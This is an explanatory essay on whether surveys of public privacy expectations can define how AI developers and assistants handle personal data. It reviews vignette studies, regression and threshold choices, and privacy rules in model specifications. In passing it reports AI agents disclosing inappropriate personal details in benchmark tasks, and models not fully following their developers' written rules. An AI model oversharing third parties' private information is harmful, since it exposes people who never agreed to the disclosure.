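# Can stated public expectations specify how AI handles personal data?

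## What it means to specify data conduct by public expectations

AI developers collect personal information and train models on it, and the assistants they build read, store and share it. One proposal is to set limits on this by asking the public. Developers and their systems would be allowed to handle personal information only in ways that people say they expect or find appropriate.

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to email the organiser of a walking holiday about who is coming. The assistant finds a message in her inbox from a friend who says he has Parkinson's disease and will not manage the hills. Her request doesn't specify whether the assistant should tell the organiser only that the friend has dropped out or also explain why. To decide this by public expectations, someone would describe the situation to a sample of people, ask whether they expect the assistant to mention the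 illness (or whether it should), and use the answers to write a rule for the assistant or to train it.

Assistants do get such cases wrong. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI agents on 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the office supplies list when personal items are close by. The agents disclosed something inappropriate in 14% to 98% of the scenarios, and twelve of them did so in more than half. These rates don't estimate everyday failure, because the researchers searched for scenarios likely to make a model overshare. Each scenario comes with a list of items that the message must contain and a list of items that it must leave out. Under the proposal, the public would decide what goes on those lists.

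The lists are an example of a *specification target*, meaning what a rule or training process treats as defining correct behaviour. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the narrower term "alignment target" for a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective for training a model. A written company rule or a statute can also be a specification target.

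If an opinion poll is only evidence about the right way to treat the friend's diagnosis, other evidence can overrule it, but if the poll defines the right way, an assistant that matches it cannot be wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this distinction for preferences, which it accepts as proxies for people's values but not as targets in themselves. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) go further for privacy. They hold that human judgment helps define privacy violations as well as label them, and they train agents on the judgments of 599 annotators, which is about the clearest existing example of the proposal in practice.

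The behaviour that needs a target is *AI data conduct*, meaning whatever developers and AI systems do with personal information, from collection and training to disclosure by an agent. The developer's conduct and the system's conduct need to be treated separately. The assistant decides what to put in the email. Its developer decides whether to keep the friend's message, whether to train the next model on it, and whether to hand a worrying conversation to the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) divides that last practice into five stages, from the conversation itself to what the authorities later do with it. The woman could be glad that her assistant reads her inbox and still be appalled to find her friend's diagnosis in a training set.

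Memory features fall between the two. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking and that 35% of the users had health-related information in memory. Something a user mentioned while seeking health advice can then resurface in an email to a colleague, the example *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives of information crossing from one context into another. A survey that asks whether "AI" may use health information does not distinguish between these uses, so it is hard to see what rule could follow from the answer.

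### What people mean by "expect"

The verb "expect" is ambiguous as well. It can refer to a belief about what will happen to one's data (a *predictive expectation*) or a judgment about what ought to happen to it (a *normative expectation*). The friend with Parkinson's may assume that an assistant reads whatever he sends her and that the company behind it keeps a copy, but still think this is wrong. A survey that records only that he "expects" it would count him as content with it.

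Two related terms are distinct from these. A *privacy preference* is what one person wants for a given use of data, while a *privacy norm* is a rule, shared in a community, about which uses of information are appropriate. A friend may not care who knows about his illness, but the norm against passing on a friend's diagnosis still applies, and an assistant that doesn't know his preference would do well to follow it. Preferences and norms can also conflict. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of American doctors, who must report certain diseases to the authorities. A patient may hate this, but it serves public health. They reviewed nine studies of privacy in language models and concluded that all nine had used statutes or people's preferences in place of norms.

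*Expecting the Unexpected* (Rao, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) measured what people think websites will do with their data. The researchers deliberately left aside what people would prefer. They recruited 240 Americans online and assigned each of them one of 16 financial, health or dictionary websites. After browsing the site for a few minutes, participants rated how likely it was to engage in each of 17 practices. These covered collecting and sharing contact, financial, health and location data under various conditions, and letting users delete their data. Two annotators read the sites' privacy policies so that the team could compare participants' beliefs with the practices the sites disclosed.

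Participants mostly reasoned from the type of site. They expected financial sites to collect financial data and health sites to collect health data, so Bank of America went against their expectations by also collecting health information from its account holders. They did not expect sites to collect contact details from visitors without an account, but sites did. Although 32% thought their site would let them erase everything, only 19% of the sites allowed it. Participants were too pessimistic about sharing, however. They assumed that sites would share their contact details for unrelated purposes such as marketing, when most of the policies ruled this out.

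The comparison is limited because a policy is not the same as what a company does, and the policies were unclear on roughly 40% of the collection practices. *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, between what 195 users believed about their settings and the settings themselves. The lesson for specification does not depend on exact figures, however. If a rule allowed companies to do whatever people predict they will do, it would permit the sharing of contact details for marketing purely because people are cynical about it. Such a rule would give the most freedom to the industries the public thinks worst of.

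A follow-up study, *Types of Privacy Expectations* (2020), asked about "will" and "want" together. It gave 1,249 American internet users one scenario, in which a bank collects its customers' browsing on health websites in order to offer them relevant services. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 whether they wanted this, thought it would happen, deserved it, and would tolerate it if it had to happen. Most people gave low ratings throughout, but average agreement that the bank *will* do it (1.48) was reliably higher than agreement that they *want* it (0.84). About a third gave different ratings to what they predicted and what they would tolerate. The gaps are small, but the researchers had picked a scenario in which they thought differences were least likely to appear. The "deserve" item, which is the closest to a normative question, is less convincing because it asked people to agree that "I deserve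 that my bank collect" the data. That odd wording alone may explain why people answered it much as they answered the "want" item.

The idea for the follow-up came from an interview for the 2016 study. One participant complained that "the expect question is a little hard to answer", because it could refer to what companies should do or what they do now. The ambiguity matters in practice because companies are also supposed to consider people's "reasonable expectations" under European data-protection law.

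### Describing the flow

Even a clearly normative question has to be specific. "Should an assistant share health information?" can't be sensibly answered without naming the recipient, who could be the friend's doctor or the holiday organiser. The usual remedy is *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the flow of information in line with the norms of its social setting. Privacy therefore doesn't require secrecy, and a patient loses none by describing symptoms to a doctor. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example of a violation, in which a friend spreads the details of someone's troubled marriage.

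An *information flow* is a transfer of data described by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale. The parameters for the email about the walking holiday are as follows.

| Parameter | In the case | A change that could reverse the judgment |
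|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman, through her assistant | The friend writes to the organiser himself |
| Recipient | The organiser of the holiday | The friend's doctor |
| Subject | The friend | The woman, writing about her own illness |
| Information type | A diagnosis of Parkinson's disease | The bare fact that he is not coming |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, between friends | At the friend's request |

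*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five elements. In its leading example, an assistant writing to John's manager mentions that John is talking to other employers, which it learned from his calendar. The disclosure would be acceptable if the assistant had learned this from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people think along these lines. Nissenbaum points to two large *factorial vignette* studies, in which researchers write short scenarios and randomly vary the details to estimate how each one affects people's ratings. All five parameters affected respondents' ratings. When a description left out some parameters, different people could interpret it differently.

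Parts of this scheme are hard to apply to AI agents. It is unclear whether the assistant is itself a sender or only the woman's tool, and *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records a discussion among specialists of how agents complicate the roles of sender and receiver. There is also an earlier flow, from the inbox to the assistant and perhaps to its developer's servers. The friend is the subject of that flow too, though he may never have used the product.

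A glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context*, allows for three results when one compares a flow with the norms. It may conform to them, it may breach them, or it may fall into a lacuna, where no norm covers it. Telling the organiser about the diagnosis looks like a breach. The assistant's search through the inbox looks more like a lacuna, as people have hardly had time to form a rule about it. Lacunas are where a survey is most tempting, and also where its answers probably have least behind them, since respondents cannot report a norm that does not yet exist. (After a breach or a lacuna the theory goes on to ask whether the practice is legitimate, which is a different question from whether people expect it.)

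### Other things to aim at

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a designer could align an AI system with, and public expectations are not among them. The simplest is *instructions*. If the woman had typed "tell him who isn't coming and why", an assistant that followed her instructions literally would disclose the diagnosis. Aligning with her *intentions* would work better, because she presumably did not mean to expose her friend. But intentions can be malicious or misinformed, and here she may have forgotten that the message was there and so had no intention about it.

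*Revealed preferences* are what a person's behaviour shows that they prefer. Data on behaviour is plentiful, but different preferences can explain the same behaviour, and some preferences harm the person who has them or somebody else. Gabriel adds that preferences adapt, so people who have had little learn to want little. *Ideal preferences* are those a person would have if rational and informed. They exclude some mistakes but not bad motives, so a well-informed gossip would still want to gossip. *Interests* are what is objectively good for people, and considering them would at least take the friend's welfare into account. But people can have an interest in something without having a right to it, and the organiser might find the diagnosis very useful to know. A system that follows *values* does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this, but that leaves open which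 individual or society.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also take account of people other than the user, such as the friend. The best argument for using public expectations as a target is probably that they can take account of such people. Respondents can picture themselves as the woman, the organiser or the man with Parkinson's, so a rule based on their answers need not favour the user.

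Normative expectations are closest to the last item on Gabriel's list, values as a society defines them. Predictive expectations match nothing on the list, because a belief about what a company will do is not a goal for anyone. Even normative expectations face Gabriel's general objection that no study of what people do or believe can establish what ought to be done, because people can be mistaken. Gabriel does not think this rules out public opinion, arguing that in practice an AI system has to align with somebody's beliefs about value, and that a community's moral beliefs help its members live together. But Gabriel wants principles that people with different moralities could endorse on reflection, and an answer to an online survey falls short of that kind of endorsement.

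### Eight tests for the answers

Klingefjord and colleagues ask that an alignment target be fine-grained, generalizable, scalable, robust against manipulation, legitimate and auditable. These criteria apply to the finished target, and survey answers must meet separate requirements before anyone builds a target from them.

To specify how AI handles personal data, public expectations should be *definite*, meaning that people have a view. In the bank survey, 12% chose "don't know" when asked for a prediction, compared with 4% when asked what they wanted. Expectations should also be *coherent*, so that one person's judgments fit together and different people agree enough to yield a rule. They should also be *robust to wording*. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question describes the same choice. If these effects are large, the person who drafts the questionnaire largely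 determines the rule.

Answers should be *related to conduct*. Researchers report a gap, called the *privacy paradox*, between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to disclose data. Where that gap exists, somebody has to choose between the words and the behaviour. Answers should also be *informed*. This matters most for predictions, which are true or false, but a judgment about what a bank ought to do also deserves less weight if it comes from someone who doesn't know what banks do. Finally, answers should be *stable*. Repeated exposure to a practice may weaken people's objection to it, an effect called *habituation*, which would let a company make a practice acceptable just by continuing it.

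For the same reason, the answers should be *independent of the party being regulated*. A company that may do only what people expect has a motive to influence what they expect. In a symposium talk summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, Noah Apthorpe describes "context gaming", in which organisations use deceptive design and similar means to make a doubtful data flow look acceptable. Companies can also affect the answers without deception. In interviews presented at the same symposium, most of 19 American high-school students were comfortable with the academic data that their schools' software collects. They had to use that software, so their comfort may have been compliance more than approval.

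Finally, the answers should be *legitimate*, meaning that they deserve to be followed. Answers can be clear, consistent, well informed and held for life, and still express a prejudice.

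## How survey answers become rules about data flows

To turn opinions into rules, researchers usually describe information flows by a set of parameters, ask people to rate short scenarios that differ in those parameters, and write rules that forbid the flows rated too low.

A developer who wanted a rule for emails like the one about the walking holiday would first choose which details to vary. There might be four recipients (the organiser, the friend's doctor, the woman's sister or an advertiser), three kinds of information (the friend's diagnosis, that he can't manage hills, or just that he isn't coming) and two conditions (he agreed, or nobody asked him). That makes 24 vignettes, and respondents rate how acceptable each one is. Because the details vary at random, a consistent difference between the ratings for the doctor and the advertiser must come from the recipient.

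*Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) found that whether a flow of sensitive information met people's expectations depended heavily on who received it and what for. Earlier surveys had asked people how sensitive they found various kinds of information, or had sorted them into Alan Westin's three types: privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". Martin and Nissenbaum repeated the main parts of those surveys and also had 569 people rate vignettes in which the recipient and use of the data varied. Westin's types mattered much less than these two factors, and even the "unconcerned" rated the vignettes, on average, as failing to meet their expectations. This gives some support to a single rule for everybody. However, respondents were asked whether a scenario met their "privacy expectations", which could mean what they thought would happen or what they thought should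 happen.

### Rating thousands of flows

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, scaled up the method. They listed eight household devices as senders, eight recipients, nine types of information and thirteen conditions, including "no condition". Of the 7,488 possible flows, they dropped those that made little sense, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, and kept 3,840.

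They recruited 2,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded the 269 who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 1,731 rated 82 flows involving the same device and the same type of information, for example a sleep monitor sending audio of its owner. Participants rated each flow from −2 (completely unacceptable) to +2 (completely acceptable), starting with a grid of all eight recipients with no conditions attached, followed by a grid of conditions for each recipient. The whole survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

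Each question received about 37 ratings, enough for the researchers to use simple averages. Consent was the only condition that produced a positive average for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. When the data would be used for advertising, the averages ranged from −1.51 to −1.24 across all recipients. Switching the recipient from the owner's immediate family to an internet provider, an intelligence agency or the owner's social media accounts changed the ratings significantly in at least 98% of comparisons.

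A manufacturer could turn these averages into rules by allowing only data flows that scored above zero, the neutral point. Its devices could then send data to any of these recipients with the owner's consent, but to none of them for advertising. This rule would ignore differences in how strongly respondents objected. They minded less when a refrigerator reported its owner's eating habits (−0.35) than when any other device did (−0.73 to −0.53), which makes sense because refrigerators store food. The rule would block all of these flows because their averages are below zero.

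It is also unclear what the rule about consent permits. One participant remarked afterwards that customers can consent by ticking a box to accept a privacy policy they haven't read, and that this might have made them answer more carefully. Flows that a device's "privacy policy permits" had negative average ratings for almost every recipient. Respondents who approved of flows with consent therefore probably had something better than a ticked box in mind, but a company could use one and still comply with the rule as worded.

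### Estimating what each detail contributes

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied the method to AI developers' own conduct. They surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Each read 30 vignettes in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations, with seven factors varied at random.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Hospital, big tech company, government agency, insurance company, university computer scientist, university social scientist, charitable foundation |
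| Recipient's location | United States, European Union, China |
| Purpose | Improving users' experience with AI, training future models, creating a public research dataset, studying AI's risks to society, personalising advertising, predicting human behaviour, assessing mental health, fighting terrorism |
| Conversations | All of them, or only those about work, social life, health, or legal and ethical questions |
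| Consent | User asked in advance, user informed, user not informed |
| Anonymisation | Yes, no |
| Identifying details | Removed, not removed |

After each vignette, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this use of their data was and how much it would concern them, with 50 as neutral.

The values in the table combine into 10,080 different vignettes. Since the survey produced 9,000 ratings on each scale, most of the possible vignettes had one rating or none, and nobody could have averaged them one by one. The researchers instead used a *mixed-effects regression*, which estimates how much each detail contributes by pooling all the vignettes that contain it. Roughly 1,300 ratings involve a hospital, for example, in combination with all sorts of purposes and protections. The formula is:

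yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢⱼ + β₂x₂ᵢⱼ + … + β₂₃x₂₃ᵢⱼ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

In this equation, yᵢⱼ is the rating that person *i* gave to vignette *j*. Each x stands for one detail, such as "not informed", and equals 1 if the vignette contains that detail and 0 otherwise. The β in front of it is the number of points the detail adds to or subtracts from the rating. Each factor has one baseline value with no x of its own, so β₀ is the predicted rating of a vignette made up entirely of baseline values. The term uᵢ is how far above or below average person *i* tends to rate all vignettes, and εᵢⱼ is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain.

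The model is called "mixed" because it has both fixed effects, the βs, and a random effect, uᵢ. The model includes uᵢ because ratings from the same person are not independent evidence, as when one suspicious person gives thirty low ratings. Without uᵢ, the analyst would usually get the uncertainty wrong.

Participants were wary overall, with an average appropriateness rating of 37.6. Not informing users lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking for their consent. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2.03 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.36. Nothing else had a detectable effect. Ratings were not detectably lower for an insurance company than for a hospital, or for training future models than for improving users' experience. Ratings of concern followed much the same pattern, although the effect of anonymisation on them narrowly missed statistical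 significance.

Tran and colleagues conclude that people care about informed consent, but their estimates support only a weaker claim, that participants objected to not being told. Informing users without asking them scored 0.37 points below asking them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results table appears to contain misprints, which are in both the preprint and the published conference paper. On appropriateness, the figures for China and the European Union exactly repeat those for the tech company and the computer scientist, so they are unreliable. The table also gives the anonymisation effect a p-value below 0.001, but the test statistic printed beside it (−2.36) corresponds to about 0.02. With 23 coefficients in the model, about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so anonymisation is the least certain of the three findings. The point estimates for the three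 protections are identical in both versions.

### Choosing the threshold

The baseline vignette has every protection the survey offered. A hospital in the United States receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user was asked for consent beforehand, and the conversations were anonymised and had identifying details removed. The model predicts a rating of 41.38 for this flow. Without notice, anonymisation or the removal of identifying details, the prediction falls to 41.38 − 4.15 − 1.36 − 2.03 = 33.84. To get a rule from these numbers, someone has to choose the minimum acceptable rating.

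| Protections | Predicted rating | Threshold 50 | Threshold 40 | Threshold 35 | Threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41.38 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| All but anonymisation | 40.02 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| All but removal of identifying details | 39.35 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| All but notice | 37.23 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
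| None | 33.84 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

A threshold of 50 is the easiest to justify because it is the neutral point of the scale, but it forbids every flow in the survey. The most favourable estimates add up to less than 46, even including those that are probably just noise. A threshold of 30 permits every flow, since the least favourable combination comes to about 31. The developer could have written either rule without the survey. Participants' distinctions between flows affect the outcome only if the analyst sets the threshold between these two values, and their answers give no reason to choose 35 over 40. The estimates are also too imprecise to support a choice between nearby thresholds. The baseline prediction has a standard error of 1.69, so a repeat of the survey could easily put the best-protected flow below 40.

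Participants never said what they wanted to forbid, and someone can think a practice rather inappropriate without wanting a rule against it. The same people averaged 62.9 when asked separately whether they would let chatbots use their chat history to give more personalised answers. A threshold of 50 would therefore allow that use while banning every transfer in the vignettes. This policy seems reasonable, but it combines answers to two differently worded questions.

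In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2021), Abdi, Zhan and colleagues tried using an algorithm to find the rules for voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. They surveyed 1,738 people, about half of whom used such an assistant. The 120 scenarios covered 15 types of data, and each participant saw 24 scenarios. The possible recipients included partners, neighbours, visitors, the company behind the assistant, advertising agencies, the police and the makers of "skills" (third-party apps that run on the assistant).

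Abdi and colleagues also began with a regression. They dropped the neutral answers, sorted the rest into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and found that the model classified about 73% correctly, both for flows to people and for flows to organisations. Their other figures imply that around 65% of the remaining answers about organisations were "unacceptable", so for those flows the model was only about eight percentage points more accurate than one that forbade them all. Abdi and colleagues judged the regressions too inaccurate for deciding whether to allow a particular flow.

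The researchers used *association rule mining*, which finds details that reliably go together with one answer. When a scenario involved an advertising agency, for instance, 86% of the answers were "unacceptable", so that rule has a "confidence" of 0.86. The researchers set the minimum confidence at 0.66 because it resembled a two-thirds majority, and ended up with 17 rules. (One has a printed confidence of 0.638, which doesn't fit the other figure given for that rule and may be a misprint.) Sixteen are prohibitions, and the only permission is for sharing data with the user's partner, with a confidence of 0.706.

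The rules still depend on where the threshold is set. If the researchers had required three-quarters instead of two-thirds, twelve of the printed rules would have remained, and the permission to share with a partner would have been dropped.

The rules can also contradict each other. One permits sharing with a partner, and another forbids sharing bank details with other people. If a user's husband asks the assistant for her account balance, both rules apply. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority, or go back to the survey answers about that exact case. Abdi and colleagues recommend the rules only as default settings that users can change, which is a more modest and more plausible use.

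### Why the recipient stopped mattering

The recipient was the most influential factor in both of Abdi and colleagues' regressions, and it also mattered in Apthorpe and colleagues' survey and in Martin and Nissenbaum's. It is therefore strange that Tran and colleagues' participants seemed not to care whether their conversations went to a hospital or an insurer.

The standard errors for the recipients in Tran and colleagues' survey are a little over one point, so it would probably have detected an average difference of four points on its 100-point scale. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain the result. The effects the survey did detect were also small, and the largest among its participants was about 4% of the scale's length. In the smart-home survey, the gap between flows with consent and flows for advertising was at least 1.8 points on a scale that spans four points, or 45% of its length.

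Tran and colleagues suggest that people see sharing chat data as a problem no matter who receives it, and rely on familiar safeguards when they judge a new technology. This fits the low overall ratings, but it fits less well with the small effect of the safeguards, unless participants also doubted that anyone would apply them.

Participants may also have skimmed, which would shrink every effect. The survey had thirty vignettes, each a plain paragraph containing seven details. In a small pilot, the researchers compared this format with one that marked the varying details. They chose the plain version because participants seemed to find it slightly easier, though the difference was not significant. In another pilot, they made participants spend at least five seconds on every vignette, but removed the requirement because the survey took notably longer and participants liked it less. They later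 discarded anyone who finished the whole survey in under nine minutes. If a five-second minimum slowed people down that much, some of them must otherwise have been reading a vignette and giving it two ratings in less than five seconds.

The smart-home survey may err in the opposite direction. It listed a doctor, the police and an internet provider one above the other in a grid, which made the recipient hard to overlook and may have suggested to participants that they should treat recipients differently.

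A Belgian survey helps to separate these explanations. Bourgeus, Vandercruysse and Verhulst (2024), in *Understanding contextual expectations for sharing wearables' data*, presented 500 Flemish respondents with 18 vignettes about smartwatches and similar devices. Respondents saw the vignettes one at a time, in random order, and could not change earlier answers. The vignettes differed only in the type of information, the purpose, and whether the user or the app sent the data, and all three had significant effects. Respondents favoured sharing for research or to develop new functions, and disliked it for advertising. Showing vignettes separately therefore doesn't by itself make purpose irrelevant, but asking people to keep track of seven details at once might. The subject was also different, and people may have firmer views about step counts than about chat logs.

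The regression formula could also hide an effect. It adds up the contributions of separate details, so it can only measure whether people respond better or worse to hospitals on average, across every purpose. The survey paired hospitals with purposes at random, and some pairings were odd. A participant was as likely to read about a hospital that wanted conversations for fighting terrorism as about one that wanted them for assessing mental health. If people approve of hospitals in one role and are alarmed by them in another, the two reactions can cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero.

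This matters because contextual integrity predicts that people judge the details of a data flow in combination. Abdi and colleagues built one such combination into their scenarios by distinguishing skills that need the data from skills that don't. People accepted an email skill receiving their email, but not a music skill receiving it. The regression on chat data could have included terms for pairs of details, but pairing recipients with purposes alone would have added 42 coefficients. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives.

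Some of the discrepancy probably comes from wording. In the ChatGPT vignettes, every recipient was an institution, with no partner or family doctor for contrast. Participants read that somebody had "asked" for their consent, but not whether they had given it, whereas in the smart-home study, the devices' owners had consented. A quarter of the ChatGPT vignettes described anonymised conversations that still contained identifying details, which is hard to picture. Even the conclusion that only transmission principles matter depends on what is labelled a transmission principle. Apthorpe and colleagues counted use for advertising as one. By that classification, Tran and colleagues tested eight more transmission principles and detected no effect from any of them.

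### Rules from a single survey

Developers could adopt different policies depending on which survey they used, and each could truthfully claim to follow the public's answers. A developer who relied on the ChatGPT survey might tell users, anonymise their conversations, remove identifying details, and then share the conversations with anyone for any purpose. An insurer could then receive people's health questions on the same terms as a hospital. A developer who relied on the voice-assistant survey would refuse to share data with advertisers, whatever the protections. One who relied on the smart-home survey would give anonymisation little weight, because it changed the ratings significantly in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

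Another problem with the first policy is that it can permit transfers without evidence that people would accept them. It leaves the recipient out of the rule because insurers and hospitals had similar averages across a mix of purposes, but those averages don't show that people would accept any particular transfer to an insurer. It would be safer to ask people about the same flows in at least two formats, such as a grid and separate vignettes with few details, and to write a rule only where the results agree. Flows with conflicting results would stay unsettled, and an assistant that encountered one could ask its user.

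However, a second format would not help with the friend's diagnosis. In the smart-home, voice-assistant, smartwatch and ChatGPT surveys, the data always concerned the person who used the product. The friend with Parkinson's disease doesn't use the assistant and appears only in someone else's inbox. Apthorpe and colleagues left children, spouses, roommates and guests for later studies to limit the number of questions. A rule about what an assistant may reveal about its user's friends would need a survey with questions about those friends' data.

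## How people's privacy judgments are built into AI models

Public opinion about privacy has no effect on an assistant until a developer builds it into the model. The developer can write down how the model should behave and train it to follow that description. Or people can judge examples of model behavior, and the developer can train on those judgments without stating a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public about written rules, but privacy was a very small part of those exercises. The fullest attempt to train on people's privacy judgments uses PrivacyAlign, a dataset that Tamber and colleagues built with 599 annotators.

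### Written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a rule called "Protect people's privacy" requires the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when anyone could find it online. What counts as private depends partly on context. The assistant may give out a public official's office phone number but not a personal one, "given the high expectation of privacy". The rule doesn't specify whose expectation this is, or whether it is a prediction or a judgment about what is right. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level, so users and outside developers can't override it.

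The rule has an exception for material that users supply themselves. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, the assistant should comply, because the user already has the information. Neither the rule nor the exception settles what the assistant should write to the organiser of the walking holiday, because the woman isn't requesting private information about her friend. Her assistant has already found it and must decide whether to share it with someone new.

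The privacy rule in OpenAI's Model Spec is older than the company's main survey about the document. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed it among the rules of the first version, which came out in May 2024. In the 2025 survey, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI had previously trained this model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the rules.

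The survey provides little evidence about privacy. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the twelve parts of the Model Spec that inspired the prompts. They include the chapter containing the privacy rule, but not the rule itself. The largest disagreements between participants and the Model Spec concerned political content, sexual content and pseudoscience. OpenAI also warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. Because the privacy rule is at the top level, OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to change it even after a clear public verdict.

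OpenAI's staff make the final decisions about the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the result. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, and some of that feedback may have affected the privacy rule. But the Model Spec covers only how the models behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't fully comply with it. Other policies determine whether the company keeps the friend's message or trains on it.

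Anthropic trained a model on principles that came from the public. In its "constitutional" method, an AI model compares possible responses against a list of written principles, and its choices are used for training. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them through Polis, an online deliberation platform. They then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on a standard one. The two performed about equally well, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias, especially about disability and physical appearance.

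Those results don't concern privacy, but one of the public's principles does. As published by Anthropic (2023), it reads "Choose the response that least invades privacy." This sets an aim but names no recipient, type of information or transmission principle, so the AI model that applies it has to supply nearly all of the content, including what counts as an invasion. Taken literally, it favours whichever email reveals less, even if the recipient is the friend's doctor. The next principle is to choose the response that is as helpful as possible, and the wording of the two doesn't establish which takes priority.

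Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on lists like this. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have good values in the way that a person can, so it leaves more of a decision like the one about the email to Claude's judgment. The public also has a looser role. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* quotes Anthropic's hope that an outside community will come to critique such documents. Criticism can improve a constitution, but Anthropic remains free to ignore it, so public expectations are far from defining correct behaviour.

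Asking people for their reasons might produce more specific principles. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to generate constitutions from people's reasons and values. In OpenAI's survey, participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues used them to score new answers. A given participant preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. Detailed criteria therefore helped predict what people wanted, but they were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking than an individual's preferences.

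### How PrivacyAlign collects its labels

PrivacyAlign asks people to compare two messages that an AI agent might send, and uses their answers to guide training. It has no written rule about diagnoses or phone numbers. Unlike the device and chatbot surveys, it includes many cases where the private information belongs to someone other than the user.

Three openly available language models invented all the scenarios. Each started from a random first name and made up a person, a short story, an instruction to an AI agent, and lists of sensitive and relevant details. The models then wrote the results of 3 to 14 searches that the agent might have run in email, calendars and similar tools, with the sensitive details mixed in with ordinary content. The agent's memory also contained a few facts about its user.

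The models kept writing too many medical stories, so the researchers limited any one subject area to a quarter of the dataset. They also rejected scenarios that contained certain medical terms but lacked a healthcare label. This rule could remove a holiday email that mentions an illness if the model had labelled it only as travel. In the final dataset, 24.0% of scenarios involve finance and 19.6% healthcare.

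A more consequential filter removed scenarios that did not seem to produce a leak. The researchers first kept only scenarios in which a simple agent leaked something, as judged by the model that had written the scenario. The three models then drafted final messages and judged each other's drafts. Annotators saw a pair of messages only if all three models judged that both were sensible and that at least one leaked something, and a majority rated one better than the other.

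As a result, annotators never saw scenarios that looked harmless to the AI judges. If the public objects to some kind of disclosure that all three models consider normal, the dataset will mostly lack examples of it. Annotators could still overrule the models on the pairs they saw, by rejecting a leak the models had identified or finding another. The labels can therefore be used to correct AI judgments about suspicious messages, but not to measure how often AI judges overlook a problem.

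The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each annotator read the story, the instruction and the two messages, marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, and chose the better one. They had to explain their answers, considering what would feel "invasive, unnecessary, or risky for the subject". This normative question focuses annotators on the person the data describes, which suits the case of the friend with Parkinson's. However, the annotators answered as outside observers, and the people involved in a disclosure may see it differently.

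Some features of the task pushed annotators towards particular answers. The instructions told them to put privacy first when choosing between messages, and the website displayed a warning if they preferred the only message they had marked as leaking. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of how people would weigh privacy against usefulness on their own. The stories, written by an AI model, could also give away the answer by stating the norm, although annotators were free to disagree with it. In one, a health administrator is writing to a school about a child's eyesight, and the story mentions something in the medical record that the school must not learn.

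After submitting their answers, annotators saw an AI-generated summary of the details in each message and could revise any of their answers before finalising them. The summary gave no verdict on privacy, and annotators had already answered, so I don't expect it distorted the labels as much as the filtering did. It could still have drawn their attention to details they had read and thought unimportant.

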